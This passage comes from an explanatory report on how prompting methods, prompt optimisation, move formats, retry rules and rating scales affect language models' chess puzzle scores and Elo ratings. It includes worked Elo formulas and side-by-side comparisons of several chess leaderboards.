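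Worked examples can also harm reasoning models in other subjects. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models solved problems similar to the question. On a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percentage points, and three lowered it by up to 35. The models sometimes copied steps that didn't fit the new problem. Those examples contained long explanations, while the chess examples gave only moves, so the comparison with Luna is loose.

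*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) directly tested whether the content of examples lowers accuracy. In a text classification task, adding examples lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 58.3% to 55.9%. When the researchers kept the examples in the prompt but stopped the final token from attending to them, accuracy rose to 59.3%. They ran this test only on a compressed version of that one model.

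Prompt search also risks overfitting, which means choosing a prompt that suits the training puzzles but not new ones. Three methods gave Luna new prompts based on training scores, but its average on the test puzzles fell slightly with all three. Outside chess, *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found average gains of 7.9 percentage points on the examples used for tuning and 5.2 on new ones. The risk is greater with little training data. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA had 30 training examples, and its prompts scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the prompt it started from. Lesort and colleagues had 559 training puzzles, which should have reduced the risk.

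### What the winning prompts contained

The most successful prompts for Flash Lite were short. They averaged 930 characters, of which about 78% were examples and 22% chess advice. One of them kept the original instruction word for word and simply added three solved positions:

| Side to move | Answer in the example | Effect of the move |
|---|---|---|
| White | `f8g8` | Checkmate |
| Black | `g3g2` | Check |
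| Black | `Re3+` | Checkmate |

The third answer is in SAN and the other two are in UCI. It also ends in `+` instead of `#`. The prompt still worked, so clean formatting of the examples can't have been essential.

Examples seem to account for most of Flash Lite's improvement. BootstrapFewShot, which changed only the examples, raised its accuracy by 6.1 points, while GEPA's longer instructions added only 0.7. Dynomight's three hand-picked examples gave GPT-4o a similar boost.

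Better formatting can explain only a small part of the gain. Under the original prompt, 4.9% of Flash Lite's replies were illegal or unreadable. If all of these had been legal, and right as often as its other moves, its accuracy would have risen by about two points. The three examples above may have helped by directing the model towards checks. Mate-in-two puzzles showed some of the largest average gains across the three models that Lesort and colleagues examined in detail.

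GEPA's winning prompts were longer, averaging 2,109 to 3,626 characters depending on the model. They were mostly chess instructions, with some formatting rules and a persona. GEPA raised the average score of six of the eight models, though usually only slightly.

Few of the gains came from hard puzzles. The three models examined in detail improved mostly on puzzles rated below 2200, and only Flash Lite improved on those rated 2000 to 2200. Puzzles rated 2000 or higher need three to five correct moves, and the models found more of these moves but seldom all of them.

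### Moving a prompt to another model

Lesort and colleagues tested whether the prompts contained generally useful advice by giving one prompt from each of seven models to the seven other models. They left out Luna as a source because its best prompt was the original one. Of the 49 combinations, 31 raised the average score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged.

The prompt found for Jev 1.13 raised the scores of all seven other models, by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 17.6% with it, higher than with any prompt found for DeepSeek itself. The prompt found for Flash Lite raised that model's own score more than any other prompt raised the score of the model it was found for, but it lowered the scores of five of the seven other models.

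Unlike the other models, Jev can only choose from the list of legal moves. A prompt could not raise its score by preventing illegal or unreadable replies, so the search could only reward prompts that led to better moves. That may have produced advice that other models could use too. Flash Lite's best prompts relied on examples, which hurt several other models in the main test. Lesort and colleagues did not test either explanation.

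The transfer results also need some caution. For each source model, the researchers chose the prompt with the best single score on the test puzzles, then measured transfer on the same puzzles. A prompt that happened to suit those puzzles could look better for other models too. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers in every run, so the researchers counted any change in its score, however small, as significant.

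Results from other subjects are less encouraging than Jev's. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving optimized prompts between models on a language-inference test lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that optimized prompts usually helped other models, but less than they helped the model they were made for, and sometimes made the other models perform worse.

### From puzzles to play

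Lesort and colleagues then tested whether the puzzle prompts improved play against Stockfish. They used ten starting conditions: the normal starting position as White and as Black, and eight positions from common openings. The model played each condition three times per prompt, making at most ten moves per game. They calculated regret in centipawns, using only accepted moves.

| Model | Mean regret, original → optimized | Median regret | Games lost by checkmate |
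|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 56 → 53 | 8 → 8 | 0 → 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,608 → 4,517 | 47 → 33 | 9 → 6 of 30 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7,094 → 7,030 | 71 → 48 | 14 → 9 of 30 |

None of the decreases in mean regret was statistically significant. For DeepSeek and Qwen, this is only weak evidence that the prompts had no effect, because very large penalties for missing or allowing checkmate dominate their means. Their median regret fell, as did their combined losses by checkmate, from 23 games to 15, though that drop could be chance.

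Flash Lite is a clearer test because it gained the most on puzzles and its mean regret varied little between runs. It improved by three centipawns, with a margin of error of roughly ten, so a large gain is unlikely. It did better from five of the starting conditions and worse from the other five. Its illegal or unreadable replies rose from 5 in 278 attempts to 10 in 267.

Better puzzle scores may not lead to stronger play, because puzzle positions are not typical of games. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* benchmark also uses only positions with a single best move. In a game, most positions offer no winning tactic, and nobody tells the player when one appears. If a tactic is available in one position out of twenty, and a better prompt raises the chance of finding it from 26% to 34%, the player would find one extra tactic about every 250 moves, or roughly one every six 40-move games.

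A player also has to avoid giving the opponent such chances, and puzzles hardly test this skill. Advice to look for checks could even hurt play in a quiet position, where a check may only help the opponent move a piece to a better square.

The test games ran for only ten moves from an opening position, which left little time to reach the mating attacks where the prompts helped most. Longer games might show a benefit that these missed.

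A search could instead score prompts by how well the model plays. *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (Fernandes, Fehring and Eimer, 2026) does this in BabyAI, a set of simple grid-world tasks. On one task, the standard agent never succeeded, while the optimized system succeeded up to 72.5% of the time with the same language model. The optimized system also split the work between an agent that described the situation and one that chose the action, so the prompts alone may not explain the difference.

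The same approach would be affordable in chess, at least for cheap models. One GEPA run in the puzzle study scored about 3,436 attempts. If each attempt were a game in which Flash Lite made 40 moves, its moves would cost about $23 in total at the prices Lesort and colleagues paid with the original prompt.

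## How format and test rules turn into an Elo rating

A prompt can change the moves a model plays and the number of games it finishes. A published Elo rating depends on both, as well as on the choice of opponents and the rules of the test.

### Fitting a rating to results

The Elo formula gives the average score that a player rated `R` should expect against an opponent rated `R_opp`:

```
E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opp − R) / 400))
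```

Rearranging it turns a score `s` into a difference in rating:

```
R − R_opp = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s))
```

A player who scores 70% against an opponent is about 147 Elo points stronger. The same gain in score adds more points when the score is near 0% or 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 70 points, while going from 85% to 95% adds 210.

When a model plays several opponents, Kolasani and colleagues treat the opponents' ratings as fixed and look for the model rating at which the predicted points add up to the points scored. Suppose a model scores 24 out of 30 against an opponent rated 1000 and 9 out of 30 against one rated 1400. At a rating of 1250, the model's predicted scores are 24.2 and 8.9, which together are almost exactly the 33 points it scored.

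The standard error comes from the same predictions:

```
SE = 1 / ((ln 10 / 400) × √(sum of E × (1 − E) over all games))
```

In the example, the 95% margin after 60 games is about 103 points either way. After 30 games against a single opponent, it is about 124 points if the model scores 50% and 285 if it scores 95%. Frequent draws narrow these margins. A model that wins every game or loses every game has no finite rating, and the online leaderboard of Kolasani and colleagues leaves its Elo blank.

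The method assumes that one number describes a player against every opponent. The results for o3 at low reasoning effort in *LLM Chess* don't fit that assumption well. The last column here is calculated from each score separately.

| Opponent | Opponent's rating | Score of o3 (low) | Implied rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | −122 | 95.0% | 389 |
| Dragon engine, level 5 | 750 | 71.9% | 913 |
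| Dragon engine, level 10 | 1375 | 3.0% | 771 |

The published rating is 758, which includes 35 points that Kolasani and colleagues add because the models always play Black. The fit itself gave 723. Both Dragon results in the table imply a higher rating, so games against weaker levels must have pulled it down. Timeouts may be part of the reason, because the researchers counted them as losses against Dragon. Such losses lower the rating most against opponents the model would normally beat.

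### What illegal moves cost

A hypothetical example shows how much illegal moves alone can affect a player's score. Suppose a player is exactly as strong as its opponent, makes 40 moves a game, and has the same independent chance `p` of making an illegal move on each turn. The first illegal move forfeits the game. The player finishes a share `(1 − p)^40` of its games without forfeiting and scores half the points in those.

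At `p` = 0.25%, the model finishes about 90% of its games, scores 45% and appears 33 Elo points weaker than it is. At 5%, it finishes about 13%, scores 6% and appears 465 points weaker. The quality of its legal moves is the same in both cases.

The two rates are close to those of the completion model and of the best chat prompts before training in the GPT-3.5 fine-tuning study.

The rating loss also depends on the opponent's strength. A player 800 points stronger than its opponent should score 99%. If it forfeits 10% of its games, it scores just under 90% and appears only 374 points stronger, so the 0.25% rate that lowered its rating by 33 points in an equal match now lowers it by 426. Against an opponent 400 points stronger than the player, the same rate lowers the rating by about 19 points. A tester who wants to know how well a model chooses moves should therefore avoid very weak opponents,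 especially if illegal moves lose the game.

Real games break the assumptions in several ways:

- Illegal moves cluster. If most of them occur in a few confusing games, more of the other games finish and the loss is smaller.
- They become more common as the game goes on, at least for the ChatGPT versions that people tested in 2023. A model that wins quickly may escape them.
- A forfeit in a lost position costs nothing, but a forfeit when two queens ahead costs a whole point.

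Acher's games with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct provide a rough check on the example. At temperature 0 with the original header, leaving out the 9% of games with an illegal output raised the model's rating by 47 points. In the example, a similar share of forfeits would lower the rating by about 33 points. But the model was already losing many of the excluded games, so the 47-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of illegal outputs.

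### Forfeits, retries and random moves

Most harnesses let the model try again when its first attempt fails. Under the example's assumptions, and if a second attempt is no more likely to fail than the first, this rule changes the rating loss as follows.

| Chance of an illegal move per attempt | Forfeit at the first | Forfeit at the second in one turn | Forfeit at the third in one turn |
|---|---|---|---|
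| 0.25% | −33 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | −465 | −33 | −2 |
| 20% | −1,671 | −386 | −98 |

Suppose a better prompt cuts the rate of illegal moves from 5% to 0.25%. The measured Elo gain would be about 432 points if an illegal move forfeits the game immediately, 33 if the model gets one retry, and 2 if it gets three attempts. A paper could report any of these as the effect of prompt format on Elo.

If a model must forfeit the game at its first illegal move, as in Acher's tests, prompt formats that change how often it plays illegal moves have a larger effect on its Elo rating. The same applies to formats that change the layout of its answers, because test software usually counts an unreadable reply as an illegal move.

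*LLM Chess* allows three attempts, which hides occasional errors but not frequent ones. Its retries also help the model more than assumed in the table, because the error message includes the position as a FEN. *ChessArena* allows five retries before a forfeit.

Retries help less when a model repeats its mistake, and a model that always does so gains nothing from them.

Dynomight gives the model ten attempts to produce a legal move, then plays a random legal move if they all fail. This rule almost completely hides how often the model attempts illegal moves, so differences between formats come mostly from the quality of the moves. It also sets a floor on the results, because a model that never produced a legal move would play exactly like a random player. The rule suits a study of how well a model chooses moves, but the results are little evidence of whether the model can play a game unaided.

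When forfeits count as losses, a model can rank far below a random player. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard that allows one retry, fixes its random player's rating at 400. In November 2026 it rated gpt-3.5-turbo at −500, with 47.8% of first attempts legal, and GPT-4 at 6, with 86.9% legal. The random player had won 1,458 of its 2,003 games. Most of those wins were probably forfeits, as in *LLM Chess*.

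### Published ratings side by side

Three tests that describe their setup show how much can differ between ratings that all look like Elo.

| | Kolasani and colleagues (*LLM Chess*) | *ChessArena* | *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Unicode board on request | FEN, in most setups | FEN and ASCII board |
| Earlier moves | None | Last ten | All, plus the model's previous reasoning |
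| Legal-move list | On request | Given to most models, but not to o3 | None |
| After an illegal move | Loss after three failed attempts | Forfeit after five retries | Forfeit after one retry |
| Main opponents for the rating | Dragon engine | Other language models | Engines of fixed rating and language models |
| Scale | Chess.com estimates | Its own pool, starting at 1500 | Lichess Classical |
| o3 | 758 (low effort) | 1948 | 1334 |
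| Random player | −122 | 1524 | 400 (fixed) |
| Maia-1100 | Not tested | 2220 | 1628 (fixed) |

o3's rating varies by almost 1,200 points. Much of this variation comes from differences between the rating scales, since Maia-1100, a network that imitates a human amateur, is also rated nearly 600 points higher in *ChessArena* than on the Lichess scale. In both tests, o3 is rated a little under 300 points below Maia.

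Despite that agreement, subtracting a constant would not convert one scale into the other. The random player is 696 points below Maia in *ChessArena* but 1,228 points below it on the Lichess scale. Part of the reason is that the Lichess-scale leaderboard assigns its random player a rating of 400, the lowest Lichess allows, instead of measuring it. *ChessArena* measures its random player mainly against language models, some of which forfeit many games.

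According to the summary written by Claude in July 2026, the best model on *ChessBench* was Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149, followed by GPT-5.5 at 1119. The summary omits what the prompts contained, how many attempts a model got and who the opponents were. On *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, Gemini 3.1 Pro has 2037 at medium effort and 2178 at high effort, while GPT-5.5 reaches at most 523. A constant offset between the two rating scales can't explain why the gap between these models is 30 points in one test and about 1,500 in the other.

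Results from the two tests also differ on legality, which doesn't depend on the rating scale. GPT-5.5 had a coherence score of 0.890 on *ChessBench*, so at least 89% of its games had no illegal move. On the Lichess-scale leaderboard, 2% to 3% of its first attempts were illegal when it reasoned. If errors were independent, at most about 45% of 40-move games would have no illegal first attempts. The setup evidently affects this model, but the prompt, the reasoning settings and the help with legal moves could all have differed.

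Kaggle's Game Arena, which gives models both FEN and PGN but no legal-move list, rates them only against each other. Chessdom quotes the organizers as saying that each pair of models played over 40 matches, without tools or move validation, to build "a robust Elo-like ranking". Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings. Such a ranking can show which model is ahead under that prompt, but it can't place the models among human players unless some of the opponents have human ratings.

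Another project, the AI Chess Leaderboard, keeps separate lists for "Continuation" and "Reasoning". Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed the April leaders as Gemini 3 Pro at 1810 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1869. Separate lists make sense if the two tasks require different prompts, but because the leaders are different models, comparing their ratings can't show how much the change of task affects a model's rating.

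Even human players' ratings do not transfer directly between rating systems. Kolasani and colleagues warn in their leaderboard notes that ratings from different player pools, such as those of Chess.com and FIDE, are not comparable. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* uses a survey of players to estimate FIDE equivalents, and converts a Lichess rating of 2037 to a FIDE rating of about 1825. It gives no conversion for ratings below 1715, so most of its language models have no FIDE estimate.

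The newest ratings are also imprecise. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort led that leaderboard with a rating of 2243 after 13 games (95% interval 2038 to 2449). GPT-6 Astra at high effort had 1996 after 61 games (1895 to 2096). It is clearly ahead of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which had 1643, but the order among the top few models is uncertain.

### How far one model's rating can move

The best evidence on format comes from the few tests that rated the same model twice on one scale. The table gives the change in rating for each. The *LLM Chess* figures are calculated from game scores against the random player, and the *ChessArena* figures come from its leaderboard.

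| Test | Change to the prompt | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Chess* | Unicode board → FEN | o4-mini +336, Grok 3 Mini +12 |
| *LLM Chess* | Board and list on request → both in the prompt | o4-mini +409, Grok 3 Mini +79 |
| *LLM Chess* | FEN without a legal-move list → with one | o4-mini +186, Grok 3 Mini +190 |
| *ChessArena* | FEN without a legal-move list → with one | Gemini 2.5 Pro +203, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking +87, DeepSeek-V3 +71, GPT-4.1 +63 |
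| *ChessArena* | Conversational history → FEN, both with a list | −13 to +143 for four models |
| *ChessArena* | Written reasoning forbidden → allowed, with FEN and a list | DeepSeek-V3 +171, Qwen3-235B-A22B +114, GPT-4.1 +103 |

Most of the changes are between 0 and about 200 Elo points. A 200-point difference is enough to reorder a leaderboard, and corresponds to a score of 76% in games between the two versions of a model.

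The two largest values are uncertain because they come from only 30 games under each prompt, and o4-mini's better scores were close to the top of the scale. Even if o4-mini lost none of its games, the margin of error on its gain from FEN is roughly 200 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 203 points has a margin of about 215, so it could be due to chance.

Only the first row compares different ways of writing nearly the same position. The other changes also alter the help a model receives or the work it has to do. If prompt format includes all of these changes, a reasonable estimate for models from 2025 is that it changes a rating by up to about 200 points in most cases and perhaps 300 to 400 in unusual ones. The effect could be larger where one illegal move loses the game, and smaller for models that read every format well. Nobody seems to have published ratings for a 2026 model under two different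 formats.

Prompt format may have had a much larger effect on GPT-4's rating. Acher's 2023 estimate of 1305 is about 1,300 points above the model's rating on the Lichess-scale leaderboard, whereas the two estimates for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 1696 and 1643, nearly agree. With one move per message in SAN, about two-thirds of Acher's GPT-4 games against Stockfish contained no illegal output. The leaderboard sends the full position and asks for a move in UCI, and 13% of GPT-4's first attempts there were illegal. At that rate, under 1% of 40-move games would contain no illegal moves if errors were independent. *ChessArena* results are consistent with a format effect, since non-reasoning models produced legal moves at least as often from a conversational history as from a FEN. However, Acher and the leaderboard used different opponents, and OpenAI may have changed GPT-4 between the two tests.

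Reasoning effort can matter far more than any of the measured changes in format. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* uses the same kind of prompt at each setting:

| Model | Little or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 328 (minimal), 649 (low) | 1866 (medium), 1755 (high) |
| GPT-5.1 | 487 (none) | 1430 (high) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 175 (none) | 1010 (high) |
| GPT-5.2 | 645 (none) | 1072 (high) |

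Elicitation includes these settings as well as the prompt, so it can move a model's rating by over 1,000 points. More effort doesn't always raise the rating. GPT-5.5 was rated 523 at low effort and 378 at high effort, but the difference could be chance.

### Making ratings comparable

*Debunking the Chessboard* already warned in 2023 that an experimenter has to choose among many variations of such a test. A rating that others can interpret needs a record of those choices:

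- the model version, reasoning setting and token limit
- the full prompt for a sample turn, including the board format, the earlier moves and any list of legal moves
- the number of attempts, what the model sees after an error, and how the test scores timeouts
- the wins, draws and losses against each opponent, with the source of the opponent's rating and with forfeits counted separately

Separate counts of forfeits let readers see how much a rating depends on the model playing legal moves. Readers still can't fully work out the result under another rule, because nobody knows how the forfeited games would have ended.

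Chess Arena, an open site unrelated to the benchmark with a similar name, comes close to this kind of record. It rates each combination of model, provider, harness and settings separately, and reports illegal moves per 100. But it also publishes one rating per model that pools all its configurations, which hides the differences between them.

Testers could measure the effect of format directly by having the same model play the same opponents under two prompts. If the opponents are about as strong as the model and no games are drawn, estimating the Elo difference with a margin of error of 100 points takes about 93 games under each prompt. At the average costs on the Lichess-scale leaderboard, those 186 games would cost about $18 with Gemini 4 Argon at medium effort and $735 with Gemini 3.1 Pro at high effort.
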